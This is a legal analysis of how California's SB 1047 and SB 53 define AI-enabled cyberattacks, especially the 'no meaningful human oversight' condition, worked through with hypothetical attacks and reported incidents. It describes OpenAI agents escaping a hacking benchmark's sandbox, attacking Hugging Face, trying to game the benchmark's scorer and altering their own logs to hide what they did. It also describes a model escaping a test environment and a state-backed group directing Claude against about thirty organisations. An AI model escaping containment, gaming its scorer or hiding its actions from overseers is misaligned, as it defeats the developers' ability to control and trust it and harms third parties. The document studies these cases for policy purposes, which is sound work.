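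Developers would have had to apply this test before training a model, by deciding whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. One way to exclude it was to show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a smaller model that plainly had no such capability. A capability also counted if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability would have had to adopt safeguards, such as the ability to shut the model down. It would also have had to refrain from training if there was still an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" could use the capability to cause a critical harm, a condition that treats a human attacker and an autonomous model in the same way.

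The difference this test depends on is hard to measure. The draft did not specify whether "more difficult" referred to money, time or skill, and a developer would have needed some idea of what attackers can do without its model. The result could also change even if the model did not, since a capability that was hazardous one year might not be hazardous the next if criminals got better tools elsewhere. "Precise instructions" is a cruder measure of uplift, but a judge can apply it by reading the model's output.

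The exclusions for public information in SB 1047 and SB 53 would apply to a textbook explanation of a flaw, but probably not to a new program or a step that an agent carries out. The July 2025 draft had no such exclusion.

### How people read "precise instructions" in 2024

The phrase does not seem to have been a main point of dispute in 2024. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, presented four of opponents' claims about SB 1047 as among the most significant false ones. They concerned how confident developers had to be that a model was safe, the penalty for perjury, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and which companies had to comply. None was about the wording on cyberattacks.

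Even sympathetic readers paraphrased the cyberattack clause in ways that changed its meaning. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* listed damage from a model giving precise instructions but left out attacks that the model conducted. Zvi described the damage as coming "either via precise instructions in a way not otherwise available, or done autonomously". The cyberattack clause didn't require that the instructions be otherwise unavailable or that the model act autonomously. The first condition came from the exclusion for public information, and the second was closer to the condition in the separate clause on other crimes. Taken literally, Zvi's version leaves out attacks that a model carries out under a person's direction, which the bill covered. Brookings mentioned a cyberattack on critical infrastructure costing over $500 million but didn't say what the model had to do.

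Critics complained more broadly that developers would have to answer for misuse they could not foresee. According to Brookings, Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead the governor's working group, said developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model". The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings replied that the bill had never required certainty. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty, and the final version required only reasonable care. Perjury would have required a statement the developer knew to be false, so a mistaken prediction about misuse would not have been enough.

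A further reply is that the wording on cyberattacks was narrow enough to test. Without imagining every use of its model, a developer could check whether the model would write precise instructions for attacking a power station. This reply is weaker for the catch-all clause, which did not name any particular kind of help to test for.

Some critics in online debates feared that SB 1047 would make it illegal to release a model that could write a decent computer virus if users could get around its safeguards. Defenders pointed to the bill's exclusion for information that an ordinary person could find in public sources. The critics answered that this exclusion would rarely help, because an ordinary person cannot write a virus, however much information is public. The defenders responded that the exclusion depended on what people could access, not on what they already knew, and that smaller AI models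 had made a great deal accessible.

The defenders were right about the wording, but the exclusion would not always apply, as the critics said. A newly written virus is not public information just because a skilled programmer could have written it. The critics' conclusion was still too strong, because the bill prohibited release only where there was an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, and most viruses come nowhere near causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The critics also assumed that writing a virus was the kind of help the bill covered. If code did not count as precise instructions, the cyberattack clause would not have applied to a virus that a person used, and only the catch-all might have.

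The worry had more substance for models that anyone can download and modify. Brookings noted that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading models of this kind in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Such a person could therefore quickly undo a model's refusal to write attack instructions. Brookings accepted that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model of this kind without restrictions, but added that this would matter only to the extent that negligence law did not already require the same care.

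## What "no meaningful human oversight" requires

SB 53's clause on cyberattacks depends on what people did during the attack, while its clause on CBRN weapons depends on the quality of a model's help. A cyberattack counts only if the model engaged in it "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the California Legislature did not define any of those words.

No agency has an obvious duty to explain what "no meaningful human oversight" means. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make regulations about which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers dropped that power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the Office of Emergency Services' rulemaking power as a power to designate federal rules that are at least as strict as SB 53. No court ruling or official guidance on the phrase seems to have appeared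 by November 2026. That month, Ziosi and colleagues described California as still making its first choices about implementation, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents.

Developers therefore have to interpret the phrase for themselves. A report of a critical safety incident must include the reasons the incident qualifies, so a company reporting an autonomous attack would have to explain why it thought the attack had no meaningful human oversight. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the Legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so it may reveal little about how companies interpret the phrase.

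Some commentators have shortened the phrase in ways that change its meaning. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, keeps only "meaningful human oversight", while the Future of Privacy Forum writes "without meaningful human intervention". If a person watches an agent but never intervenes, the agent's conduct falls outside Goodwin's version and within the Forum's. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists large attacks on power grids and harmful actions without meaningful human oversight as separate examples of catastrophic risk. This suggests that an attack on a power grid could count even if a person supervised it, which the enacted clause does not allow.

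### Whose oversight, of what, and when

The clause does not specify whose oversight counts. The route next to it is more specific, covering a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user". This difference suggests that lawmakers meant "human" to include more people than those two, and the word certainly covers a criminal who runs the agent. Most readers would take the attacker to be the main person whose oversight counts.

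Read literally, though, "human" also includes the victim. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That was human intervention in the ordinary sense. If it counted, the definition would exclude any attack that the victim's staff resisted. A court would almost certainly limit the phrase to people on the model's side of the attack.

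Whether a developer's monitoring counts as human oversight is a harder question. AI companies look for abuse of their services, and an employee may read a suspicious exchange or close an account. SB 53 uses "oversight" in roughly this sense elsewhere, where it requires frameworks to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. If such monitoring counted as oversight of a customer's attack, a company could argue that having an abuse team puts every attack carried out through its service outside the definition. That argument is weak where the team noticed nothing, because nobody can meaningfully oversee an attack without knowing about it. It is stronger where the team noticed the attack and let it continue while gathering evidence, but accepting it would have the strange result that the developer's knowledge excludes the incident from the law.

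Whether oversight is meaningful depends as much on what is overseen as on the person overseeing it. Grammatically, the conduct that lacks oversight has to be the same conduct that "is" a cyberattack, but an attack can be a campaign against thirty companies, the break-in at one of them, or a single command on one machine. If the attack is the whole campaign, a person who chose the targets and set the goal has already overseen a good deal of it. If each action is a separate attack, hardly any attack by an agent has human oversight. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Even over ten hours, that is about one every two seconds, too fast for a person to approve each one.

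A unit in between, such as getting into one organisation's network, probably fits best. It is large enough for a person to judge, and approving the whole campaign does not automatically cover every intrusion within it. But the severity test requires a "single incident" to cause all of the loss, which encourages a developer or a court to treat a large operation as one unit.

The same problem arises when the person's task is legitimate. KQED describes a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model was told to escape from a sealed-off computer system and contact the researcher. The model succeeded, then found a route to the wider internet. The researcher had overseen the escape, but that does not mean anyone had overseen what followed. If the model had then attacked another company, supervision of the original task would have been a poor reason to treat the attack as having meaningful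 human oversight.

The three nouns also differ in timing. Intervention happens while the agent is running, and supervision usually means continuing attention, but oversight can include setting limits beforehand or reviewing records afterwards. The attack counts only if all three are missing, so a hacker who writes careful limits into the agent's instructions and leaves it running overnight may have exercised oversight without any supervision. Reading the records the next morning should not count as oversight, since the attack itself took place "with no" oversight, but the text does not settle this either.

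Most of the law's duties apply before any attack has happened. Catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer assessing a new model has to judge whether it could carry out a large attack unsupervised. The developer can't rely on most attackers watching their agents if it can foresee that some would not. At this stage, the meaning of "no meaningful human oversight" determines whether the developer should test for an agent that can finish an attack from a single instruction or one that can finish if someone occasionally tells it to go on. After an incident, the phrase applies to what particular people did.

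### A narrow reading and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the clause excludes attacks under ordinary human direction. A person who picks the target and can stop the agent counts as overseeing it, however little they do in between. The clause then covers agents that run out of control and agents that someone launches and leaves unattended.

On a broad reading of the clause, a person's oversight is meaningful only if they understand the attack well enough to judge whether it should continue. Approving every stage without knowing what the agent has found or will do next does not count. The clause then also covers attacks in which a person was present throughout but the agent made all the real decisions.

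| What people do | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chooses the target or notices the attack | Covered | Covered |
| A person chooses the target, starts the agent and leaves with no way to stop it | Covered | Covered |
| A person chooses the target and could stop the agent, but never looks | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A person approves each stage without understanding it | Not covered | Covered |
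| A person checks the agent's findings, rejects some and changes its course | Not covered | Not covered |

The word "no" is the best support for the narrow reading. Lawmakers could have kept "limited" from the July 2025 clause on other crimes, but they chose a stricter condition. The list of nouns also supports this reading, because a single meaningful intervention is enough to exclude an attack, even if nobody supervised the rest.

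The word "meaningful" is the best support for the broad reading. If any human involvement were enough, lawmakers could have written "no human oversight", so the word must exclude some involvement. But involvement can be meaningful either because it has a real effect on what happens or because the person understands what is happening. A gang leader who knows nothing about computers but decides whether an attack goes ahead has a real effect without understanding the attack. If "meaningful" refers to real effect, it still serves a purpose under the narrow reading, because it excludes the involvement of a person who merely owns the account or could in theory have found out about the attack.

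Committee staff gave some support to the broad reading in their September 2025 analysis. They attributed the danger to the models' "ability to operate with minimal or no human prompting". "Minimal" allows for some human involvement, which suggests staff were not thinking only of agents that nobody controls. But prompting is only one kind of involvement, since a person can type one sentence and then watch for hours. The analysis also describes malicious entities using AI to "initiate" large attacks. That word fits a person who launches an agent and leaves, but such an attack counts under both readings.

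The enacted findings are also relevant, since they still name AI-enabled hacking among the risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". They do not say which of their three examples (hacking, biological attacks and loss of control) belong to which group. Loss of control looks like a malfunction and a biological attack like a malicious use. Hacking could be either, since a person can direct it or an agent can do it against everyone's wishes.

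If hacking is partly a malicious use, the definition should cover at least some attacks that a person wanted. That rules out the most extreme narrow reading, on which only runaway agents count. It does not require the broad reading, because a criminal who launches an agent and walks away has also put it to a malicious use. Findings can help a court choose between two meanings of an unclear phrase, but they cannot restore the human-directed attacks that lawmakers removed from the definition.

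The definition's clause on evading control supports the same conclusion. That clause already covers an agent that escapes from its developer or user. If the cyberattack clause covered only such agents, it would be nearly pointless, and courts avoid readings that make a clause redundant. The cyberattack clause must therefore cover some attacks by agents that are doing what their users want.

Another bill from that summer was more specific about human oversight, but it is little help in interpreting SB 53. *SB 833* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the same hearing date in July, describes a proposal for a standard approach to human oversight of AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure. Designated staff would have had to set up an oversight mechanism. A supporter of the broad reading could argue that legislators thought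 of oversight as an organised activity by responsible people. A supporter of the narrow reading could reply that legislators knew how to require this and left it out of SB 53. Both arguments are weak because SB 833 treated oversight as a safeguard that agencies would have to provide, whereas in SB 53 it is a fact about someone else's attack.

On balance, the text fits a position between the two readings. Because the phrase says "no" oversight, it is hard to argue that an attack was unsupervised if a person made an informed decision at one important moment. The mere power to stop an agent is also hard to count as "meaningful" oversight when nobody is paying attention. It is uncertain whether the phrase covers cases where people pay attention and can stop the agent but understand little of what it is doing.

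### How other laws treat a token human

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar boundary. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, having one employee press a button does not take a decision outside the article, although it would if "solely" were read literally. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

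The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A bank had refused a loan to a customer with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number while the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the two companies could divide the work so that neither had to answer to the customer under Article 22.

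For cyberattacks, SCHUFA supports looking at which step settles the outcome. If an operator always accepts an agent's recommendation, the recommendation is in practice the decision. The European guidelines support the broad reading more directly, because the competence and relevant data they refer to are matters of understanding. The difference in wording weakens both comparisons, because "solely" can lead a regulator to ask whether a human did enough to matter, while SB 53's "no" can lead one to ask whether a human did anything that mattered at all.

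California has its own definition of human involvement, in rules the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote for businesses that use technology in place of human decision-making for things like jobs, loans and housing. The state approved the rules on September 23, 2025, six days before Newsom signed SB 53. Under them, a person is involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A gang member who approves whatever an agent proposes might have the authority but would fail the other two conditions.

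This is the most useful comparison for the broad reading because it comes from the same state in the same month. A court could still set it aside, because SB 53 does not refer to the privacy rules or contain the phrase "human involvement", which the rules define.

These rules also differ from SB 53 in purpose. A bank has a reason to add a token reviewer, since human involvement frees it from stricter duties, and regulators had to prevent that. The bank employs the reviewer and can train them, and the review protects the customer. An AI developer cannot escape SB 53 by adding a token human to an attack. It does not choose or train the person supervising the attack, and that supervision protects nobody. The developer, like the bank, benefits if a human was supervising, but the main reason for demanding real involvement is missing.

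The debate on autonomous weapons is a closer comparison, because there too the human wants to cause harm. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into that debate in 2013. States have discussed it at the United Nations since then without agreeing on a definition. Some want a person to approve each attack, and others accept control through the design of the weapon and limits on where and how long it operates. They disagree about which unit of action a person must control and when, and SB 53 leaves the same questions open.

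The United States Department of Defense avoided the phrase in its directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon can be both autonomous and supervised. Under SB 53, by contrast, a cyberattack with meaningful human supervision falls outside the clause, however much of it the agent does alone.

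The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system has to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it, and the outcome has to be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Control in this sense does not require constant watching, so an agent that attacks the targets its operator wants, for the operator's reasons, could be under meaningful control while the operator sleeps. This supports part of the narrow reading, although the requirement of understanding belongs to the broad one.

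### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had detected the campaign in mid-September, just after lawmakers settled the wording of SB 53, and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. SB 53 was not yet in force, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the losses came near the law's threshold, but the case is a good test of its condition on human involvement.

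Anthropic estimated, from records it did not publish, that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from gathering information to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decisions about which data to take. By Anthropic's account, the model worked for hours at a time between these points, while the human reviews took minutes.

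The percentage does not settle the legal question, because SB 53 does not measure shares of labour, and a person can oversee work without doing any of it. People decided whom the group attacked, how far it went and what it stole. On the narrow reading, this is clearly oversight, so the campaign falls outside the clause.

On the broad reading, the result depends on how well the operators understood what they approved. A few minutes of review after an agent has worked for hours could be a formality. But Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the group had to check its results. People who check results, discard the false ones and decide what to do with the rest are doing what the California privacy regulator requires of a reviewer. So the campaign is probably outside the clause on the broad reading too.

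The campaign could still be covered if each task between two decision points counted as its own cyberattack, because some of the break-ins would then have had no human supervision while they happened. This is the best argument for covering the campaign, but each task followed a human authorisation, so the argument succeeds only if meaningful oversight requires continuous supervision.

Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention", but the same account gave the humans a supervisory role. A developer deciding whether to report such an attack under SB 53 could cite either description to support its decision. "Without substantial intervention" describes limited involvement, while the enacted clause requires that there be no meaningful involvement.

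### The breach of Hugging Face in 2026

The people in the July 2026 case made different decisions. OpenAI's researchers chose to measure their models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. They switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in an isolated test environment. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but were not told to leave the environment or break into another company.

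The agents made the remaining decisions: they left the environment, picked Hugging Face as a target and divided the work among themselves. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report and an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The two organisations identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents spent most of their effort trying to get the benchmark's automatic scorer to accept their solutions as legitimate, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent coordinated others and assigned them to work on hiding what they had done.

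That lead agent did something like supervision, but SB 53 requires the oversight to be human. Agents directing other agents don't meet that requirement, however well they are organised. Likewise, software that monitors an agent's output provides human oversight only if a person receives its warning in time to act on it.

OpenAI had monitoring, but it did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. According to Forlini, the core of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert came on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is compatible with this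 timeline, but the discovery came about a week after the attack had peaked.

On either reading, the attack took place with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Nobody at OpenAI chose the target, knew that the attack was happening or approved any part of it. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, the company described dangerous actions "that no human directed". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary from shortly after the breach, wrote that the agents had seemingly acted "without express instruction by humans". These statements alone don't rule out supervision, since a person can supervise something without having directed it, but the timeline shows that there was no meaningful supervision either.

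A lawyer for the developer could still object that OpenAI's staff started the agents and could have shut them down at any time, because the agents ran on the company's machines. If the power to stop an agent were enough, even this attack would count as supervised. The narrow reading avoids that result only because it also requires a person to have picked the target, and the researchers' target was a set of test problems.

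The other objection is that OpenAI had earlier warnings. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, and the company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called it an "open question" what OpenAI knew and when. Even if OpenAI knew in May that its agents sometimes misbehaved, that would not mean it oversaw what they did in July. The case would be harder if it emerged that an employee had seen the attack under way and let it continue. On the narrow reading, the cyberattack clause might then not apply, though the separate provision on evading the developer's control still might.

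METR and Redwood described a large project by the agents to alter the logs of their own actions. Suppose a researcher had been reading those logs and approving each stage on the basis of false entries. The researcher would have been attentive and able to stop the agents, but the approvals would have been worthless. On the broad reading, the attack would count as unsupervised. On a strict version of the narrow reading it would not, which is a good reason to doubt that version.

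California's authorities have not had to decide any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had already doubted that it fitted any of the law's four kinds of reportable incident, but for reasons unrelated to human oversight. The Attorney General has announced an investigation, but the harm was limited enough that he could finish it without interpreting the oversight condition.

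### Attacks under close supervision

Suppose two gangs use the same agent to attack the same hospital group, and each attack causes $2 billion in damage. The first gang starts the agent and leaves it unattended, while the second reads the agent's findings, corrects its mistakes and approves every step. Only the first attack meets SB 53's definition. The second falls outside it because the gang supervised the agent, even though the model did nearly the same work.

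The second gang may well be more dangerous, because a competent person can keep an agent from wasting hours on a false result or alerting the victim. In the espionage campaign, the operators had to check what Claude reported because some of it was false. Human oversight in data protection law is meant to make harm less likely. SB 53 uses similar language for attacks in which the supervisor is the threat and supervision makes harm more likely.

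On the narrow reading, the second gang could fall outside the definition with much less effort, by choosing the target and keeping the ability to shut the agent down. On the broad reading, its members have to know what they are doing, so amateurs who approve everything stay inside the definition and professionals fall outside it. The broad reading is at least a little closer to the law's concern with people who could not have managed alone, but it also puts a state's best hackers, with the most capable agents, most clearly outside the clause.

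SB 53's oversight condition affects developers. It will not change how attackers behave, since the law places no duties on them. A company that makes its model better at working alone has to consider whether it has increased a catastrophic risk, but it has nothing to assess under the cyberattack clause if it makes the model more useful to a hacker who stays involved in the attack. In practice the two improvements often come together, because a model that can do long tasks reliably is useful both ways. A developer that tests for autonomous attacks will therefore also learn something about how well its model helps human attackers.

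After an attack, the developer may also be unable to tell whether it had meaningful human oversight. The developer can see an instruction to continue that reaches its service, but not whether a person read the agent's findings before sending it or a script sent it automatically. Anthropic could count decision points because the group had used its service. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer may see nothing. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but it may never discover one if that depends on knowing whether someone in another country was paying attention.

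## Which attacks each definition leaves out

Each definition combines a loss threshold, a list of routes and, in most versions, some exclusions, so an attack that fails one clause may still qualify under another. To find the gaps, this section therefore checks six invented attacks against the full definition in each of three texts: SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it in August 2024, SB 53 with the amendments that the Assembly committee proposed in July 2025, and SB 53 as enacted.

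In all six cases, the model and its developer are large enough for every version to cover, nobody dies, and the model makes a real difference to the attack. Whether a definition covers the attack therefore depends mainly on how the harm comes about. SB 1047 covered four routes to harm: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight (the crimes clause), and "other grave harms" of comparable severity (the catch-all).

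### Real losses as a yardstick

Two past attacks caused enough damage to exceed every threshold. In June 2017 NotPetya, a program that copied itself between computers, spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world and wiped their data. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. In February 2024 a ransomware gang disabled Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for hospitals and pharmacies across the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion. The NotPetya figure is a rough total of losses at many firms, but each attack would exceed every threshold even if the true damage were half the estimate.

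The kind of loss is a bigger problem than the amount. SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property", but most of UnitedHealth's total was the cost of responding to the attack, and the rest was lost business. The $22 million ransom was plainly a loss of property, but a court might not say the same of consultants' fees or lost revenue. The July 8 draft had "damage to rights in money or property", which fits financial losses a little better, but the committee replaced it. SB 1047's cyberattack clause referred simply to "damage".

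If financial losses do not count as property, an attack as costly as the one on Change Healthcare could fall below SB 53's threshold even if an agent carried it out alone. The results in the table assume that financial losses count.

### The results

| Attack and loss | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackout:** a group follows a model's exact plan and cuts the power in part of California ($3 billion) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
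| **Worm:** a person releases self-spreading malware that a model wrote, and ordinary firms suffer ($10 billion) | Uncertain | Covered | Not covered |
| **Ransom:** an agent does nearly all the work against a payment processor, and a gang approves the key steps ($3.1 billion) | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| **Unattended agent:** a user tells an agent to ruin a carmaker and leaves ($1.5 billion) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
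| **Test escape:** an agent under test at its developer destroys a storage company's data ($2 billion) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Ports:** a foreign state's operators use unknown flaws that a model found to close California's ports ($4 billion) | Uncertain | Covered | Not covered |

The July text covers all six because each model either conducted a cyberattack or assisted in one. The other two columns need more explanation.

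### The blackout, one change at a time

SB 1047 covers the blackout because the model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53, the enacted law, does not cover it, because the group carried out the attack and the model only advised. SB 53's other categories don't apply either, since a power cut is not a CBRN weapon and a model that answers its user's questions has not evaded anyone's control.

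Each row in this table changes one feature of the original blackout to show what each definition depends on. The last row instead changes only the supervision in the row above it.

| Change | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: a video game company instead of the power grid | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Place: a distant grid whose failure barely affects California | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
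| Help: the model explains a weakness and the group works out the plan | Probably not covered | Covered if the explanation mattered enough | Not covered |
| Help: an agent carries out the plan and the group approves every step | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Human direction: the same agent works with nobody supervising it | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Of these changes, only the change in human direction affects whether the enacted law covers the attack. Under SB 1047's cyberattack clause, it makes no difference whether people supervise an agent, but the target, the place and the precision of the help all matter.

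California's SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure by the effects of its loss "in the state". An attack on a grid in Florida would have counted under that clause only if the grid's failure also had a debilitating effect in California. SB 53 has no such limit, so it can cover an unsupervised attack on a foreign grid.

### The worm

The worm's victims are retailers, law firms and factories. SB 1047's cyberattack clause does not cover the attack because these firms are not critical infrastructure. NotPetya hit a wider range of victims, including the shipping company Maersk, whose port terminals might have qualified. But Maersk put its loss at no more than about $300 million, below SB 1047's $500 million threshold. The rest of NotPetya's $10 billion in damage would have counted toward the threshold only where it also came from attacks on critical infrastructure.

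The crimes clause might cover the worm, because it included conduct that would be "aiding and abetting" if a human did it, and a programmer who knowingly writes a worm for a criminal is aiding a crime. But the model must also act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An agent that spends a night writing and testing the worm by itself fits that description, while a chatbot whose user reads and corrects every draft does not fit it well.

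An attack may also fall outside the definition if the user lies convincingly to the model. The clause depends on what would be a crime for a human, and a human programmer who believed the user was testing a company's own defences would not be guilty of aiding the attack. This would be an odd result, but it seems to follow from the wording.

The attack might still have fallen under the catch-all clause. A loss of $10 billion is easily severe enough, but the clause covered only harm to "public safety and security", which may not include a law firm's lost files. The clause would more likely have covered a worm that also disabled hospitals.

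SB 1047's exclusion for public information would probably not have helped the developer. NotPetya's makers combined a break-in tool leaked from the US National Security Agency with a publicly available password-stealing program, but a worm that a model assembled from such parts would still have been new.

The enacted law more clearly leaves out a worm that a model wrote and a person released. Nobody supervises the worm while it spreads, but the law requires "a frontier model doing" the listed thing, and the worm is an ordinary program. The clause on evading control does not apply either, even if the worm spreads much further than the person wanted, because the person has lost control of a program, not a model.

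SB 53 would count the attack if the worm sent what it found on each computer to a frontier model and followed the model's replies, because the model would then be choosing the next steps of the attack without supervision. A worm that did the same damage to the same firms but did not keep consulting a model would not count.

### The ransom gang

The target of the ransom attack, a payment processor like Change Healthcare, is probably critical infrastructure, because hospitals and pharmacies across California would struggle to get paid without it. SB 1047's cyberattack clause covers a model "conducting" an attack on such a target, regardless of the gang's approvals.

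Under SB 53, the gang's approvals probably determine whether the attack is covered. The gang is in a similar position to the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign, who approved each new stage and checked what the agent reported. The enacted law would cover the attack if the gang's approvals were too uninformed to count as meaningful, or if the gang stopped giving them.

A different target would not have helped the developer much under SB 1047. If the gang had attacked a clothing retailer, the cyberattack clause would not have applied, but the crimes clause probably would have. The agent did nearly everything, so human oversight was arguably limited, and extortion is a crime in the Penal Code. SB 1047's focus on critical infrastructure therefore mattered more for models that advise attackers than for agents that carry out attacks. An attack on a retailer would have fallen outside the crimes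 clause only if the gang had supervised the agent closely, not just approved a few steps.

SB 53's clause on evading control could still cover part of the ransom attack. Suppose the gang tells the agent to lock the processor's files but leave the backups alone, because a victim who can never recover the files has less reason to pay. The agent deletes the backups anyway, and this causes most of the loss. Although the gang supervised the attack, the loss counts if disobeying the gang's orders amounts to "evading the control" of the user.

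"Evading" suggests more than a mistake, though. An agent that misread its orders probably hasn't evaded anyone, but one that hid the deletion from the gang probably has. To tell the difference, the developer would need a record of the orders and of what the agent reported back, which it would have only if the gang used the developer's service.

A court would have good reason to reject the broader argument that any agent working for criminals has evaded its developer's control, because the developer forbids such use and the gang had to get around its safeguards. The clause does cover evading the control of the "frontier developer or user", so evading either one's control is enough. But here the gang evaded the developer's control, while the agent did as it was told. The argument would also cover most attacks that people direct, so the condition on human oversight would have almost no effect.

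### The unattended agent

The user in this case rents servers, tells an agent to put a rival carmaker out of business and has no way to reach the agent afterwards. SB 1047's cyberattack clause may not apply, since a single carmaker is hard to describe as critical infrastructure. The crimes clause does apply, because nobody supervises the agent and breaking into computers to damage them is a crime under California's Penal Code. Models may have no intentions in the legal sense, but the clause covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it.

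SB 53, the enacted law, covers the attack because no one supervised the agent. If the user could have stopped the agent but never checked on it, coverage would depend on how much oversight counts as meaningful. If the user had read the agent's reports and redirected it, SB 53 would not cover the attack, though SB 1047 might still have treated occasional checks as limited oversight.

Changing the user's goal makes less difference. Suppose the user only wanted to win customers from the carmaker, and the agent decided on its own to wreck the carmaker's systems. SB 53 still covers the attack, because its condition concerns oversight, not whether the user wanted a crime. The agent may also have evaded the user's control, but only if it broke limits the user had set.

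Whether the agent causes the damage in one incident or many could matter more. Ruining the carmaker through one break-in would be a single incident, but the enacted law might not add up the losses from thirty smaller attacks on suppliers over a year.

### The test escape

An agent that breaks out of its developer's test and destroys another company's data meets SB 53's definition in two ways. It carries out an unsupervised cyberattack, and it evades its developer's control. SB 53 refers to a developer's "development" and "use" of a model, so the definition applies even if no customer had access.

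SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't exempt evaluations. The statute's only exception for them is in the reporting rule for models that deceive their developers. It covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so it doesn't cover a test of hacking skill. KQED overstated the exception when it wrote that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

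The real breach fell outside all three definitions for a different reason. It did far too little damage, so it could have been reportable only under the rule on deception. Arnold and Llerena examined that rule's conditions in July 2026. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought it arguable that the evaluation was not designed to elicit such deception. They thought the hardest condition to meet was that the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", because an incident with little damage and no injuries falls far short of a billion-dollar loss.

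The August report by METR and Redwood Research described agents altering their own logs, which strengthens the case on deception but does not settle the last condition. One could argue that an agent that breaks into another company unsupervised has taken the route SB 53 lists, only on a smaller scale. The Office of Emergency Services nevertheless concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

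Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". If he meant critical harm, he was wrong, because the losses were far below $500 million. His claim is much stronger if he meant the reporting requirement. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would not have required deception, injury or a minimum loss for a report. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach revealed an existing risk and did not increase it.

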